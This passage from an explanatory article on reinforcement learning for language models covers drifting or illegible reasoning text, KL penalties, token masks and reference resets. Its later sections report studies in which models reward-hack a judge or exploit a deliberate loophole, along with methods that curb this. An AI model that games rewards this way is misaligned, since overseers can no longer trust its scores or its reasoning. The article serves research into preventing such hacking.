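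Some examples are more like a change of meaning. In one problem, a dog's grooming costs $100 before a 30% discount. The trained Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100 and then $70, before giving the cost of the grooming as $70. The arithmetic is right, but the phrase refers to the dog instead of the grooming. This could be a new convention or a small model's error, and the experiment didn't measure whether the model used the phrase consistently enough to tell which.

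The results for all three models fit the hypothesis about unfamiliar tasks, but only Qwen represents the familiar case, and it differs from the other two in many ways. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar problems would be a stronger test. Sullivan and Koller note that their models were small, that they used one dataset, and that the drift they saw was much milder than the illegible reasoning reported in some leading models.

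### Compression, leftovers and filler

Strange reasoning could come from compression as well as from purposeless drift. Many developers penalise long answers, so a model might invent a shorthand that conveys more in fewer tokens. Some language mixing fits this explanation. Li and colleagues note that the English word "undefined" is one token, while two Chinese equivalents each take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

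Other shorthand does not save tokens. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examined DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty. While solving puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", each of which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake typical of people who type by sound. The essay concludes that such reasoning imitates people's hurried notes, a style the model learned from human text.

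Imitation doesn't explain why o3's production version wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". These may be useless leftovers from training. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so a useless phrase in a successful answer becomes more likely along with the steps that solved the problem. It becomes less likely when it appears in a wrong answer. Over many answers these changes should roughly cancel, but in a limited run, chance can leave some phrases far more common than before.

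The words could also be filler. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, regardless of the token's content. Sullivan and Koller tested this in their own runs by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another question. The probability of the original answer fell for every model, so the content mattered. This rules out pure filler in small models with readable text, but it is only weak evidence about o3's repeated words.

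Some of the repetition may come from later training. In the comments on the essay, someone who had worked on tests of o3 reported that the repeated phrases came almost entirely from safety training, which in this case acted directly on the reasoning. Words like "watchers" had already changed meaning before that stage. Another commenter suggested that newer models inherit odd habits when developers train them on earlier models' reasoning.

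According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the same discussion, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, as shorter or more precise wording would, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop. Strange text from a single model can therefore have several causes.

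## Limits on the policy and what they cost

Gibberish, private vocabulary and many exploits are very unlikely under the starting model, so developers often limit how far the policy can move from it. A KL penalty is a soft limit that allows any text but reduces the reward for unusual text. A token mask is a hard limit that sets the probability of some tokens to zero. Other limits apply to the weight updates.

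### The policy a KL penalty aims for

For a single prompt, let $R(y)$ be the reward for text $y$. The penalised objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ handles the constraint, and setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

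$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy multiplies each text's starting probability by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose one text has a starting probability of $10^{-6}$ and a reward of 1, and all other texts have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the text's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, to 0.022. The other texts keep a total weight of almost 1, so the text's final probability is about 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the final probability is 99.8%.

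The same calculation applies to a group of texts with equal rewards, such as all the correct answers to a question. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty keeps a group unlikely under the best policy if its starting probability is well below one in 22,000. DeepSeek used $\beta = 0.001$, which lowers the threshold to about $10^{-434}$. A penalty this small excludes almost nothing from the best policy, but it can still slow changes to the policy and make training steadier.

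Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, because the same factor multiplies each probability. If a correct answer in plain English starts out 1,000 times as likely as the same answer in mixed languages, it should stay 1,000 times as likely. In principle, the penalty therefore prevents both language drift and the loss of variety among correct answers, without an extra term such as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward.

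The penalty is much less precise against reward hacking. It treats an exploit and an original solution the same if they have the same starting probability and the same score, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses the solution.

A real network may also fail to reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 0 or 1. With these rewards, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed as $\beta$ shrinks. A network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, so training can only reach the best one the network can represent.

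Dymetman's toy example has three correct texts and two wrong ones. One candidate policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps the original ratios among the correct texts, while another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single text 88% of the probability. Calculated from the published probabilities, the second policy's penalised reward is higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. A small penalty can therefore favour a collapsed policy, even though the ideal policy for the same $\beta$ is varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the loss of variety to maximising average reward, and a KL penalty counteracts this loss only if developers tune it carefully.

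### Fixed, moving and reset reference models

A fixed reference model limits the total distance the policy can travel. If the reference is instead the policy from the previous round, each round applies the factor again. When every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the same policy that a fixed reference would give with a penalty of $\beta/n$. With $\beta = 1$, the text in the example above gains only a factor of 2.7 per round, but after 20 rounds it still reaches 99.8%. A reference that follows the last step therefore limits the policy's speed. It guards against sudden jumps but not against slow drift or slow reward hacking.

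Resetting the reference policy occasionally is a compromise. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference every 400 steps, using 26 references over 10,400 steps. *Scaling Up RL* explains that if the reference stays fixed during a long run, the KL term can gradually dominate the objective and shrink the updates. NVIDIA used a KL penalty of only 0.0001 and reset the reference when validation scores fell or levelled off. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. However, each reset also cleared the optimiser's record of past gradients, and some coincided with new data or settings, so the new reference may not be the only cause of the improvement.

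If the policy has already learned an exploit when the reference is reset, the new reference contains that exploit, and the penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning it. StablePrompt's anchor reduces this risk by moving only after a measured improvement, but this works only if the exploit doesn't also raise the measured score.

### Training with and without the penalty

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with penalties from 0.05 to 1. In the set-ups that trained stably, stronger penalties resulted in lower accuracy.

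The results also depended on how the software computed the penalty. No program can sum the KL divergence over all possible texts, so training software estimates it from sampled tokens. Let $p$ be the policy's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the reference model's. The simple estimate is $\log(p/q)$. A popular alternative, $q/p - 1 - \log(q/p)$, has the same average and usually varies less. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss.

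| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(p/q)$ | Stable, best results | Unstable in several runs |
| $q/p - 1 - \log(q/p)$ | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, the usual form in GRPO |

Subtracting the alternative estimate from the reward causes collapse because it can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5. Training should make this token more likely. The simple estimate is −6.2, so subtracting it from the reward gives the token a bonus. The alternative estimate is about +493, so subtracting it makes the token even rarer. Adding the simple estimate to the loss also fails, because its gradient averages to zero and so adds noise without pulling the policy back towards the reference.

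Of the two stable forms, the simple estimate in the reward scored higher than GRPO's usual form. At $\beta = 0.05$, the relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Some of the accuracy loss from a KL penalty may therefore come from the way GRPO implements it.

The penalty was most useful with stale samples, which are generated by an older version of the weights. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, in a system that kept generating text while the weights changed. Training was unstable without a penalty, and using either stable form of the penalty at 0.005 prevented the instability.

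Evidence is mixed on whether a penalty preserves variety. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), variety fell continuously without a penalty, while adding one preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared a penalty of 0.005 with none when the reward was a model's own certainty. For two of the four certainty rewards, the penalty kept the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model higher, but accuracy hardly improved. Yue and colleagues, by contrast, found much lower pass@128 with a penalty than without one.

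The quality of the reference model probably explains some of the disagreement. *Benefits and Pitfalls* concludes that a penalty helps a capable starting model and holds back a weak one. Ramamurthy and colleagues saw an extreme case in 2022. On tasks the starting model did badly, the penalty pushed the policy towards nonsense, such as repeating parts of the input. Using a reference model that had already learned from examples reduced the problem. A short run from a capable model may need no penalty, as the readable prompt from RLPE suggests.

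### Masks on unlikely tokens

The first masks of this kind were meant to make a huge vocabulary manageable for small models. In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) trained a network from random weights, with no knowledge of language. It received a photograph and an answer, and had to write a question with that answer. A second model tried to answer the question, and the reward depended on how highly that model ranked the intended answer.

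In TrufLL, GPT-2 scores every word in a 14,810-word vocabulary at each step, and the policy can choose only among words whose probability is above a threshold. The table shows how often the second model's top answer was the intended one.

| Training | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Random start, full vocabulary | 1% |
| Random start, KL penalty towards GPT-2 | 1% |
| Random start, truncated by GPT-2 | 34% |
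| Supervised learning only | 38% |
| Supervised learning, then PPO with the full vocabulary | 41% |

Without truncation, one sample was just the word "Amazing" repeated. Truncation prevented such gibberish and made learning possible, while a soft penalty for straying from the same model didn't help. But the network that had first learned from examples did best, using the full vocabulary. The size of the vocabulary was mainly an obstacle for a policy that couldn't yet write, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' later explanation of early failures.

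Truncation also removed some useful words. GPT-2 had no access to the image, so it could block a word that was unusual in text but right for the image. People judged the resulting questions about as well written as those from supervised training, but less well matched to the image. The policy could also become dependent on the mask. Martin and colleagues took one version, whose mask came from a model of the task's own questions, and trained it to work without the mask. It succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 35% for the version that kept the mask.

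NLPO, the algorithm from Ramamurthy and colleagues, uses a saved copy of the policy to mask unlikely tokens. The copy ranks the possible next tokens, and the mask keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold, normally 90%. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the mask keeps the first three. NLPO replaces the saved copy with the current policy at regular intervals, so the mask changes during training.

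In the main test, the 2019 model GPT-2 had to continue film reviews as positively as possible. A classifier scored the sentiment, and perplexity measured how natural the text was, with higher values meaning less natural text.

| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO with a KL penalty, limit 0.9 | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| NLPO with a KL penalty, limit 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
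| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without a KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

The mask raised the sentiment score by only 0.009. Removing the KL penalty raised it by more than 0.2 but made the text less natural, which Ramamurthy and colleagues regarded as reward hacking. The mask did almost nothing to prevent the hacking, probably because it is updated from the policy, so once an exploit becomes likely, the next update allows it.

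A limit of 0.9 can exclude a lot of text. If the mask removes 10% of the probability at every step, only 12% of the 20-token texts that the policy would otherwise write remain possible. The policy can't be rewarded for using a rare but useful token that the mask removes. Such a token can return only if other updates make it more likely.

### Is a large vocabulary the cause of instability?

Later runs count against NLPO's hypothesis that the size of the action space is a core cause of instability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero completed its long run without a mask like NLPO's, and VeXact prevented a collapse by eliminating numerical mismatch, without removing any tokens. So a large vocabulary alone does not make training unstable.

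Unlikely tokens can still contribute, because numerical mismatch distorts them more than likely ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, prove that the two programs' log-probabilities for a token differ by at most about $2\epsilon(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in the raw scores. Sampled rare tokens also tend to have inflated probabilities, because a rounding error that raises a token's probability in the generating program makes it more likely to be sampled. Over a long answer, these errors add up instead of cancelling.

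The mask removes only tokens that are less than about 2.3 millionths as likely as the most likely token. In tests on Qwen3-14B-Base with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, training without a correction collapsed early, while training with the mask remained stable. Combining this mask with one that drops samples with extreme mismatch ratios gave the best result on AIME 2025, 27% above the uncorrected run's highest score.

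This mask can change the average reward much less than NLPO's can. Li and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the change is at most the number of tokens times the largest total probability the mask removes at any step. If the mask removes at most one millionth of the probability at each step, the average reward changes by at most 1.6 percentage points over 16,384 tokens. With NLPO's limit of 0.9, the same formula gives a bound too large to be informative.

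Together, the experiments suggest that instability can start where the hypothesis predicted, but mostly for a different reason. A large vocabulary has a long tail of very unlikely tokens, and numerical errors in that tail can destabilise a run. Developers can remove the extreme tail or fix the errors, and neither requires a small action space.

### Staying near the start without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a policy close to its starting point even without an explicit limit. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO and no KL penalty or by imitation of given answers. At the same performance on the new task, the model trained with GRPO kept much more of its performance on unrelated benchmarks.

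The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. For language models, a quadratic curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The 96% figure Lambert quotes comes from a toy task with images of digits.

The important difference was whether the training text came from the policy. Imitating only the policy's own correct answers worked much like GRPO, while a method that learned from outside examples of good and bad answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation. Learning from its own samples thus protects a policy's old skills, but it misses correct answers that the starting model almost never produces.

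Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that policy gradients reach the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy, which would keep all correct methods in their original proportions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) concludes the opposite for an idealised variant of GRPO, where, without a penalty, the correct method that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability. The first analysis treats training as repeatedly filtering out wrong samples and fitting the policy to the rest, while the second follows the gradient on a separate score for each method.

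The experiments are compatible with both. In the earlier example, a common method starts at 30% and a rare one at 3%. A policy that makes no mistakes and keeps the two methods in their original proportion has a KL divergence of 1.11 from the start, and one that uses only the common method has 1.20. A run can therefore stay almost as close to its start as a policy without mistakes can, and still lose the rare method. This makes a small KL divergence weak evidence that a model has kept its variety, though it is good evidence that the model has kept its old skills.

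### Restricting the updates

Limits on the gradient are meant to prevent reward hacking without keeping the policy close to its original text. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the weights changes the score a lot. They subtract a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective, which favours flatter regions.

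This worked better than a KL penalty in tests and stopped a small model from hacking a language-model judge on school mathematics. Resetting the reference model also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards, which may be another reason resets help. The theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens and doesn't cover exploits in flat regions.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction of the updates as well. Their method first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records how each weight matrix changes. From that change it extracts $K$ main directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that reflect their importance and sum to 1. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

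$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^{\top} G.$$

The part of the gradient that points in any other direction disappears.

They tested the method on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt, again using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Highest | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
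|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In the ordinary run, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. All the runs had a KL penalty of 0.001, which didn't stop the reward hacking. The formula for the optimum predicts this, because a penalty that small rules out almost no exploits.

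With five or ten directions, the method delayed hacking until about step 200. Judging by the batch size, two passes over the data took about 190 steps, so the last column probably ends just before those runs started to hack. With one direction, the model had not reached the hacking stage by step 400, but its peak true reward was the lowest of the three versions. The method needs clean examples, and the model can't learn a skill that requires changing the weights in directions those examples didn't use.
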